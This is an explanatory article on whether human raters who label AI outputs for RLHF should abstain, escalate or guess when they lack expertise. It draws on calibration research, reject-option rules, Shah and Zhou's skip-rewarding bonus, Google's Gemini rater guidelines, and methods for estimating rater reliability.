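# Training human raters to abstain or escalate when they cannot judge an AI output

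## How human ratings train AI models, and what it means for a rater to be unable to judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. AI developers, often through outsourcing firms, pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to compare or score a model's answers, then use those judgements to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. Raters see requests for poems and recipes, but also computer code, mathematics and medical advice that many of them have no training to assess. A rater who cannot judge an item can guess, abstain or escalate. Abstaining means giving no judgement, for example by skipping the item or choosing "cannot judge". Escalating means passing the item to a more qualified rater, a specialist or some other means of checking. Some tasks allow neither abstaining nor escalating and require the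 rater to pick an answer, which is called a forced choice.

Companies have changed their rules on whether raters may skip prompts they cannot judge. Raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluates answers from Google's Gemini models, were once told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 they were told not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* cites a later Guardian report in which one rater described working on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster. Google replied that its raters' external feedback helps it measure how well its systems work.

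### From a preference pair to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process in three steps. A developer begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters then compare its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

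Raters are usually shown two AI responses to the same prompt, called a preference pair, and say which is better. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The winning answer only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong. Some rating forms offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Others, including one that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work, have eight points and no middle, so the rater has to lean one way. Developers commonly reduce either kind of rating to a plain choice before training on it. The reward model then receives only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with nothing to distinguish a pharmacist's considered judgment from a random guess.

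Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of comparisons. The reward model gives each response a single number, its reward *r*, and the formula turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function (σ) of the reward gap, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. The formula assumes that each response has some underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it.

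Suppose someone asks for the highest safe daily dose of a painkiller. Response A gives the right figure in hedged, slightly clumsy prose. Response B gives a wrong figure in assured, well-organised prose. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training then raises B's score relative to A's. The penalty depends only on which response the rater picks, not on whether the rater looked up the dose or simply liked the prose.

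People are no longer the only source of such comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI model's costs less than a cent. Developers can also check many answers in mathematics automatically. They still use human ratings, however, and in some of the work that Lambert reviews, the best results came from sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. If this practice spreads, raters will spend more of their time on items close to the limit of what they can judge.

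### Carelessness, taste and missing knowledge

Raters often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from three early projects, in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Such figures combine cases that are largely unrelated.

Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness. Raters get bored, tired and short of time, and those paid by the item have a reason to rush. Other disagreement comes from differences in taste or values. For example, two people may read the same joke with equal attention, and only one finds it offensive. A remedy for one kind of disagreement does not fix the other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study of ratings of whether AI outputs are safe, Oesterling,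 Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend better training and quality control where raters have misunderstood the task or done it badly, clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation about whose views to include where values differ. Majority voting, the common practice, treats all these disagreements the same way.

Missing knowledge is a separate problem, and the only one that abstaining and escalating, in the sense used here, are meant to address. The rater is trying, and there is a right answer, but the rater lacks the knowledge to find it. Casper and colleagues also distinguish this from carelessness. They class simple mistakes as a tractable problem and people's inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental one that better practice within RLHF will not fully solve. In one experiment they cite, people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical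 errors, even with no time limit. Checking summaries hardly requires a specialist, so that result is more about difficulty than expertise. They also cite a finding that people overlook security holes introduced by AI coding assistants, which is closer to the problem of missing knowledge.

Gaps in raters' knowledge may be more worrying than slips, because the resulting errors are probably not random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation. A rater who cannot assess the substance of an answer can still judge it by tone, length and polish. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as one weakness of preference data that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Ten raters with the same gap in their knowledge may all favour the same confident but wrong answer, and adding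 an eleventh with that gap does not help. Surface cues can still be informative, though. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that laypeople can use the tone or crispness of a human expert's message to judge how far to trust it, and asks whether AI outputs carry similar signals.

These categories can overlap. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had experts rate AI answers on mental health, and traced their disagreement to different clinical philosophies. Escalating such an item to a specialist gets an informed opinion, but not a settled answer. In other cases, a rater has no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They argue that inattention cannot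 explain all such cases, since inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. It would make sense to skip the greeting but not to escalate it, because no specialist knows more about greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on survey research showing that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The same motives could lead a rater to guess whether a dose is correct.

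### Where there is a fact to get right

Whether a rater should abstain depends on what the rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under *evidence*, raters provide independent evidence about a plain fact or about what a community believes. Under *authority*, raters help decide how the system should behave, and their say counts because they represent the public, whether or not they are experts.

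A rating can be evidence about a fact, and Coyne's example is a rating of whether an AI model has a medication dosage right. Designers should choose raters for such an item by their expertise, and may leave out people who lack it. The same reasoning supports abstaining, because a rater who does not know the dose has no evidence to offer, and the developer loses little without that rating. Escalating also makes sense, since someone else does know the dose.

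The other purposes give raters much weaker reasons to abstain. Coyne places the question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election under authority. The election result is a fact, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A rater who abstains on such a question gives up a vote. If some groups abstain more than others, the panel stops representing the public, and handing the item to an expert defeats the purpose of having a panel. Offensive language falls under evidence about a community's views, where an ordinary member's hesitant reaction is part of what the designers want to measure. Under extension, a rater can be unsure what the company wants, and the designer is the person to ask. OpenAI's researchers did roughly this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, by answering raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat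 room.

A single answer usually raises several of these questions together. The painkiller response has a tone as well as a dose, and a rater with no medical training can judge the tone. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and rules, which would let a rater abstain on some dimensions and rate others. Google's reported instruction to rate the parts one understands is somewhat similar, but it works only if the developer keeps the ratings of those parts separate. If the developer combines them into one overall preference, a rater's judgment of the tone also counts as a judgment of the dose.

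### Calibration and sensitivity

Abstaining at the right moments takes a kind of self-knowledge that psychologists divide into calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" about a batch of answers is well calibrated if 80% of them turn out to be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which applies these ideas to language models, uses an extreme case to show how much the two can differ. A person who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one has very poor calibration but perfect sensitivity, because anyone who knows the pattern can pick out every error.

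For raters, the opposite case matters more, where confidence is calibrated but doesn't show which judgments are likely to be wrong. Suppose Ana rates 100 preference pairs that have known answers, gets 70 right, and says she is 90% sure of every one. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A developer who has seen her results can correct each report to 70%, which makes her confidence perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which items to pass on. Because all 100 items have the same confidence, a developer who sends half of them to a specialist can only choose at random, and the half that stays with Ana will still be about 70% right.

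Ben also gets 70 right and averages 90% confidence. But he gives 95% confidence on 50 of the items and gets 45 of them right, and 85% on the other 50 and gets 25 right, which is no better than tossing a coin. If he sends the 85% items to a specialist, 90% of the ratings he keeps are right, and the specialist may catch the 25 errors among the rest. Ana and Ben are equally accurate and equally overconfident, but only Ben can improve his results by abstaining.

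Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain why the difference is hard to correct. Statistical adjustment can often repair calibration, but sensitivity is a property of the judge, and improving it in the AI systems they study typically means changing how the system is built or trained. One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, Ana scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Ben scores about 0.74.

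Calibration still matters. If the developer tells Ben to pass on anything he is less than 60% sure of, he will pass on nothing, because he never reports less than 85%. The developer needs to correct his scale or set a different cut-off, and can do either only by checking his answers against known ones.

Sensitivity depends partly on skill at the task, because a person with little information about an item also has little basis for judging their own answer. Servajean and Servajean therefore favour a measure that compares a judge's sensitivity with the maximum their task performance would allow. A rater whose confidence on medical items is unrelated to their accuracy may have poor self-knowledge, or may just lack medical knowledge. In the second case, practice at self-assessment is unlikely to help much, and it would be simpler not to give that rater medical items.

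### Three views of what to do

One view is that developers should let raters decline an item or pass it on, because raters are often the first to know when they are guessing. Another is that developers should collect every rating and weight it afterwards. UK AISI proposes research on two versions of this, giving less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to raters who are less well calibrated. A third view, which doesn't rely on raters' self-reports, is that developers should test each rater with gold items (items with known answers mixed in among the others) and send each kind of work to people who have shown that they can judge it.

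The disagreement between these views is largely empirical. If people do not know the limits of their knowledge and cannot be trained to recognize them, the option to decline and confidence weights are both of little use. If they do know, it is still unclear whether raters paid per item will use the option, and who will rate the items they decline. The case for weighting ratings afterward depends on how much forced guesses harm a reward model compared with gaps in the data. Many raters also now work with an AI assistant, which may change their accuracy more than their confidence.

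## The case for letting raters decline or pass on what they cannot judge

Raters often know when they are guessing, and usually nobody else does. Letting them decline records that information, while a forced choice discards it. The developer can try to recover it later by collecting more ratings of the same pair or checking each rater against gold items, but both cost money, and asking the rater costs almost nothing.

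Crowdsourcing platforms, which give small tasks to many people online, typically pay workers by how much they complete. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, argue that this encourages workers to answer questions they are unsure of. Much of the research at the time went into statistical methods for cleaning up the labels afterwards. Shah and Zhou doubt that such methods can fix very bad data, and would rather collect better data in the first place by offering an "I'm not sure" option and making it worth using. Questions that many workers skip are probably hard, so the developer can pass them to an expert or to more workers.

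But people skip comparisons for different reasons, and the developer needs to know which. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where people choose between pairs of ideas. Someone who clicks "I can't decide" can add that they like both ideas, think them the same, or don't know enough about them. The paper's statistical model treats an abstention as a sign that the two items are nearly equal. That is reasonable when people compare two photographs to see who is smiling more. But if a rater skips the painkiller pair because they don't know the dose, the model would move the scores of the right and wrong answers closer together. A rating form therefore needs separate buttons for "about equally good" and "I can't judge".

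### How sure is sure enough

A rater who knows how sure they are still needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose that a right label is worth 1 to the developer, a wrong label does damage *L*, and escalating costs *c*. If the rater has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, and escalating is worth −*c*. The rater should answer only if the first number is larger, which means

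$$p > \frac{L - c}{1 + L}$$

If a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 3), and escalating carries a penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 2.8/4, or 0.7. For a medical dose, where the harm might be nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.88.

The net cost *c* is the specialist's fee minus the value of the specialist's label. A specialist who charges 1.2 and reliably returns a right label, worth 1, has a net cost of 0.2. If the same specialist charged only 0.2, escalating would bring a net gain of 0.8 and, with *L* = 3, the threshold would rise to 0.95. A net cost of 1 would lower the threshold to 0.5. A rater choosing between two responses can reach 50% by tossing a coin, so escalating is never worthwhile at that net cost. Abstaining, with nobody else to judge the item, corresponds to *c* = 0 and a threshold of 0.75. Raters don't know what specialists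 charge or how much damage a bad label does, so they can't work out these numbers and the developer has to tell them what threshold to use.

The rule comes from engineering. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for a system that sorts patterns into categories and may reject the ones it is likely to get wrong. In the usual version of Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and somewhere in between for a rejection. The system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if this penalty is 0.2, the system needs to know only that its chance of being right is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Raters likewise need to judge only whether their chance of being right is above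 the threshold, not its precise value. The rule also extends to cases where some errors are worse than others. The system should then reject an item when the expected penalty for its best answer is greater than the penalty for rejecting, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states formally.

A rater who misjudges which side of the threshold they are on can leave the developer much worse off. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a rater believes they have an 85% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%. They answer because they expect an answer to be worth 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4. Its actual expected value is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, compared with −0.2 for escalating. Over 100 such items, the rater produces 60 right labels and 40 wrong ones, which leaves the developer 40 units worse off than if the rater had escalated everything.

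Underconfidence is no less harmful than overconfidence. A rater who is right 85% of the time but believes the figure is 60% will escalate every item, and the developer loses 0.6 on each. If a rater is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 95%, the developer loses nothing, because answering is the right decision at either accuracy.

### Answering from memory

People follow something close to this rule when they answer questions from memory. According to Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, a person who thinks of a possible answer first judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), then gives it only if that likelihood meets a cut-off (control). The cut-off depends on the stakes, so a witness under oath should set it higher than someone playing a quiz.

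Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish quantity, the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, from accuracy, the share of the person's answers that are correct. If a witness saw five people and correctly names three, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. Adding a wrong fourth name lowers accuracy to 75% and leaves quantity at 60%. When people have to answer every question, the two measures are always equal.

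Withholding answers usually raises accuracy but lowers quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, and the trade-off worsens as more answers are withheld. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated, and spreads their confidence evenly over eleven levels from 0% to 100%. Withholding every answer below 50% confidence raises this person's accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity only from 50% to 41%. Raising the cut-off to 80% brings accuracy up to 90%, but quantity drops to 25%, because most of the extra answers withheld were right. A developer who sets a high cut-off may therefore discard good labels or pay specialists to judge items that the rater had already judged correctly.

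Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students a general-knowledge test of 60 questions, which were open-ended for some students and multiple-choice with five options for others. Everyone first had to answer every question and state their confidence. They then took the same test again and could leave questions blank. Students won a shekel for each right answer, but one group lost a shekel for each wrong answer and the other lost ten.

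| | Forced to answer | Free to skip, wrong answer loses 1: accuracy | Quantity | Free to skip, wrong answer loses 10: accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Multiple choice | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The heavier penalty did not seem to reduce quantity among students answering open questions, but the students who faced it already knew more. After adjusting for that, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

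If a skip neither gains nor loses anything, the threshold formula puts these students' ideal cut-off at 0.5 when a wrong answer loses 1 and at 0.91 when it loses 10. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' actual cut-offs averaged 0.61 and 0.84, respectively. The group facing the larger penalty therefore used a higher cut-off, but the difference was smaller than the formula implies. That group may have been more willing to answer because nobody had to pay losses out of their own pocket. A single cut-off for each student accounted for 92% of their decisions to answer or skip. Their average confidence was 89% on the answers they gave and 29% on those they withheld.

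Rating a preference pair is more like the multiple-choice test than the open one, and the students' confidence was a weaker guide to whether they were right on multiple choice. The correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.68 there, compared with 0.87 for open questions. Koriat and Goldsmith attribute some of the difference to lucky guesses, since a person who knows nothing still gets one multiple-choice question in five right. A rater who knows nothing and has only two responses to choose from gets one in two right, so raters who skip whatever they are unsure of will discard many labels that would have been right.

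### A payment rule that rewards skipping

Unlike the students, who lost nothing by leaving a question blank, a rater paid per completed item loses money by skipping one. Telling that rater to skip items when their confidence is below 75% means asking them to take a pay cut. Shah and Zhou designed a bonus that removes this conflict. The developer first chooses a threshold *T*, the confidence above which it wants workers to answer, and does not reveal which items are gold. The bonus starts at a small sum and depends only on the gold items. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

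Take *T* = 0.75, three gold items and a maximum bonus of 64 cents. The bonus starts at 27 cents and grows by a third with each right answer, to 36, 48 and finally 64. Now consider a worker who has 27 cents so far and meets an item that may be gold. Skipping keeps the 27 cents. Answering leads to 36 cents if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. A worker who is 90% sure can expect 32.4 cents from answering, and should answer. One who is 60% sure can expect 21.6 cents, and should skip. In general, if the bonus so far is *B*, answering pays better than skipping when

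$$p \cdot \frac{B}{T} + (1 - p) \cdot 0 > B, \quad \text{that is, when } p > T$$

The bonus so far cancels out, so the advice is the same for every item, however many the worker has already answered or skipped.

Other payment rules also make it worthwhile for raters to skip when their confidence is below *T*. The developer could add up payments instead of multiplying them, with a fixed sum for each right answer, *T* times that sum for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. But this pays more to people who make no effort. With the same three gold items, 64-cent maximum and *T* = 0.75, someone who picks at random between two options would get 32 cents on average, compared with 8 cents under Shah and Zhou's rule. Someone who skips everything would get 48 cents, compared with 27.

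Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies two conditions. First, workers must earn most by answering when their confidence is above *T* and skipping when it is below. Second, a worker who answers some gold items and gets them all wrong must receive no bonus, a condition they call "no free lunch". This condition looks much milder than the rule itself, which cancels the bonus after one mistake.

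The proof starts with a worker whose confidence is exactly *T*. Answering and skipping must be equally attractive to this worker, so the bonus after a skip must equal *T* times the bonus after a right answer plus (1 − *T*) times the bonus after a wrong one. Suppose the worker got one gold item wrong and skipped the others. The no-free-lunch condition makes the bonus zero. If the worker had answered one of the skipped items, the weighted average of the two possible bonuses would also have to be zero, and since a bonus cannot be negative, both must be zero. Repeating this step for the remaining items shows that one wrong answer cancels the bonus, however many other answers are right. Since the bonus after a wrong answer is zero, the bonus after a right answer must be 1/*T* times the bonus after a skip.

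Shah and Zhou prove that honest skipping is incompatible with a rule developers might also want, which is to pay no bonus to someone who skips everything. A worker who is below the threshold on every item would earn nothing by skipping them all, so they would always do better to guess. Developers have to pay people who know nothing about a batch something to skip it.

### The crowdsourcing experiments

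Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. The tasks included picking out the Golden Gate from photographs of bridges, identifying flags, textures and dog breeds, and transcribing number plates and audio clips. In each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and received a fixed sum for each correct gold answer. Another 35 could skip questions and received the multiplying bonus. The last 35 could skip or state how sure they were, and their bonus depended on their stated confidence. In all, workers completed the nine tasks 945 times.

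In the dog task, workers chose among ten breeds for each of 85 photographs. The bonus for workers who could skip started at less than a cent and doubled with each of seven gold items, up to a maximum of about a dollar.

Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered, and in most tasks they cost the same or less. To test whether the benefit held up despite having fewer answers, Shah and Zhou combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks, drawing the workers at random 1,000 times. The group that could skip still had the lower error rate in most cases, and in many its rate was half the other group's or less.

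These results support offering the option and the bonus together, but they don't show how much the bonus contributed, because no group had a skip button with ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They doubt that workers fully understand such a rule after a few minutes, and don't expect moderate changes in the sums to make much difference. They argue that the protection against gaming matters more when people work under the rule for a long time. The thresholds were also fairly low, between a third and two thirds, and a developer worried about medical errors would set a higher one.

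The rule's harshness could be a problem for people who depend on the income. A worker who answers eight gold items, with a 90% chance of being right on each, has only a 43% chance of keeping any bonus. Shah and Zhou assume that workers care only about their average earnings, and they consider this reasonable for people who do dozens or hundreds of tiny tasks a day. A more cautious worker would skip too many items. For example, if the threshold is 75%, a worker to whom four times the money is worth only twice as much would need to be about 87% sure before answering. Shah and Zhou extend their results to such workers, but the developer would have to know how cautious they are.

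The rule also works only for questions with a definite answer. A developer can write a gold item about the correct dose of a medication, but not about which of two poems is better.

### If confidence is misplaced

Both the threshold and the bonus depend on raters' confidence being informative. Ana and Ben each got 70 of 100 pairs right. With the earlier values, a right label adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 3, and an escalation subtracts 0.2, so either of them scores 70 − 90 = −20 by answering everything. If Ben escalates the 50 items he is less sure of, he keeps 45 right labels and 5 wrong ones, and his total rises to 45 − 15 − 10 = 20. If Ana, whose confidence never varies, escalates 50 items, she keeps about 35 right labels and 15 wrong ones, and her total stays at about 35 − 45 − 10 = −20.

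Koriat and Goldsmith found a worse case in a second experiment, with 30 students and 90 open questions. Some of the questions were "deceptive", meaning that they tend to bring a confident wrong answer to mind. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia name Sydney. The option to skip raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on deceptive ones, even though the students needed 50% to break even. The students used about the same confidence cut-off for both kinds of question, but on the deceptive ones their confidence had little to do with whether they were right.

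Koriat and Goldsmith ruled out difficulty as the explanation by testing ordinary questions that were just as hard. Students got 11% right when they had to answer, and the option to skip raised accuracy to 63%. People who know very little about a subject can still do well by abstaining, provided they can tell which few answers they know. Koriat and Goldsmith add that the option to skip would lower accuracy if people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

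A fluent wrong answer from an AI model could work like the Sydney question. Raters also see the candidate answers before they judge them. Koriat and Goldsmith cite an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which seeing possible answers beforehand made people more confident, whether those answers were right or wrong.

A bonus also cannot correct a mistaken belief. Under Shah and Zhou's rule with a threshold of 75%, a rater who is 85% confident but has only a 60% chance of being right expects answering to increase the bonus by 13%. Answering actually reduces it by 20% on average, and the rater, though honest, supplies a label with a 40% chance of being wrong. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that workers who know their exact confidence are an idealisation, and skipping still helped in their simulations where true accuracy varied randomly around workers' confidence. But those simulated workers were as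 likely to be underconfident as overconfident, whereas the students who were sure about Sydney were overconfident.

Raising the threshold can make up for overconfidence that is the same everywhere, but not for errors that vary by subject. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. When a system overestimates its chances in one category and underestimates them in another, no single threshold may give the best result, and they propose a separate one for each category. On images of English farmland with five types of land cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy for the same number of rejections. (They set the thresholds on the same data that they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more of them to adjust.)

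For a rater who is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about code, the equivalent would be a high confidence threshold for medical items and a low one for code. Setting those thresholds takes many gold items in each subject, and a developer who has them already knows how often the rater is right about medicine. The rater's own confidence adds information only if it separates the medical items they get right from the ones they get wrong.

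## The case for collecting every rating and weighting it afterwards

When a rater skips an item, the developer learns only that this rater found it too hard. If the rater answers and flags the answer as a guess, the developer learns the same thing and also has the guess. The developer can later check whether flagged answers help or harm the reward model, and discard them if they harm it. This is the main reason to collect every rating and weight it afterwards.

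Even poor ratings add up. If raters make mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can do better than a majority vote. When there are two options and errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is

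$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one. Someone who tosses a coin gets a weight of zero, so their answers don't affect the result. Someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 80% of the time, because the developer can reverse their answers. The developer needs to know each rater's accuracy, *p*, to do any of this.

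Ratings also cover more than facts, and a skip loses the rater's judgment of tone and clarity too.

### Google's instructions to its raters

Google adopted roughly this policy in December 2024, as TechCrunch first reported after seeing internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic. Until then, the contractors could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could skip a niche question about cardiology. Under the new guidelines, contractors "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They had to rate what they could and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

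Some contractors objected. Engadget reports that one had thought the point of skipping was to improve accuracy by sending the prompt to "someone better". Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara, who said that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not "directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure its systems in aggregate. Google also told Engadget that the new wording need not change Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to judge only what they understood. It pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released, as a separate check on whether answers are faithful to the material supplied with the question.

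Google's defence is reasonable for formatting, and random mistakes do largely cancel out in an aggregate. But a tendency to favour confident answers would remain in the aggregate and raise the measured quality of a model that had only become more confident. If Google uses the notes to discount the factual part of a rating, it has more information than a skip would have provided. Otherwise, a guess about cardiology counts as much as a cardiologist's opinion. Google did not explain what it does with the notes or respond to the contractor's point that a skipped item could go to someone better qualified.

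Weak ratings also take up paid time, and raters may not have enough of it to do the work well. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces part of a Guardian report on these raters, one of whom had 30 minutes for each task at first and later only 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. A rater working outside their field needs more time than a specialist to check the same answer.

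### Estimating reliability from agreement

Developers can estimate raters' accuracy without asking the raters about it or checking any of their answers. Most methods are based on one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. These methods work because raters who know the right answers tend to agree with one another, while raters who guess agree with others only by chance.

Suppose three raters judge the same preference pairs, each with a fixed chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raters 1 and 2 agree with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Let *c*₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of raters 1 and 2, minus 1. The algebra then simplifies to *c*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. The three possible pairings of raters give three such equations,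 and solving them gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, then *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8. Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3.

Dawid and Skene's method also handles larger groups, more than two possible answers and raters who make different kinds of mistake. Each rater *j* has a table of probabilities, the confusion matrix, in which $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that they answer *k* when the truth is *t*. The method starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely each answer *t* is to be the right one for item *i*, given the ratings $y_{ij}$ and how common each answer is overall ($\pi_t$):

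$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

It then updates each rater's table by counting how often they gave each answer, using these probabilities in place of the unknown truth. The two steps repeat until the numbers barely change. For example, if a rater with 90% accuracy picks A and two with 60% accuracy pick B, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B. If A and B are equally common, A is 80% likely to be right, even though most raters chose B.

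The developer cannot tell from agreement alone whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. The three raters above would agree exactly as often if their accuracies were 10%, 20% and 40%, so the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose rater 1 is a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time. The other two know nothing about medicine and always choose the more polished answer, which is right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every item and with the pharmacist on 58%, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and the pharmacist's at 58%. A simple vote would overrule the pharmacist just as often, but it wouldn't give the developer false evidence that the majority was always right. The formula also assigns the same certainty to unanimous answers whether they are right or wrong.

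### Using the model's own predictions

One way to reduce this dependence on agreement is to bring in another source of evidence. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' reliability while training a language model on their labels. If a question has *K* possible answers, they assume that the probability of rater *i* giving answer *y* is

$$\Pr(\text{rater } i \text{ answers } y) = \beta_i\,m_y + (1-\beta_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

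Here $m_y$ is the probability that the language model gives to *y*, and $\beta_i$ is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. At $\beta_i$ = 1 the rater answers as the model would, and at 0 they pick at random. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. Raters whose labels fit what the model has learned end up with high values, and labels from raters with low values have little effect on the model. The developer only needs to know who gave each label. This works even with one label per item, when Dawid and Skene's method cannot be used because there is no agreement to measure.

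Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four sets of labels from real people. The table shows the percentage of test items that a 250-million-parameter model classified correctly when each training item had labels from several people.

| Task (number of options) | All labels count equally | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | REALM | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks (2) | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
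| Toxic comments (3) | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Film reviews (2) | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions (7) | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

The conditions favoured REALM because the researchers wanted a wide spread of ability and so selected the people who agreed most and least with the known answers. REALM made almost no difference on the emotions task, where trained raters of similar quality had supplied the labels.

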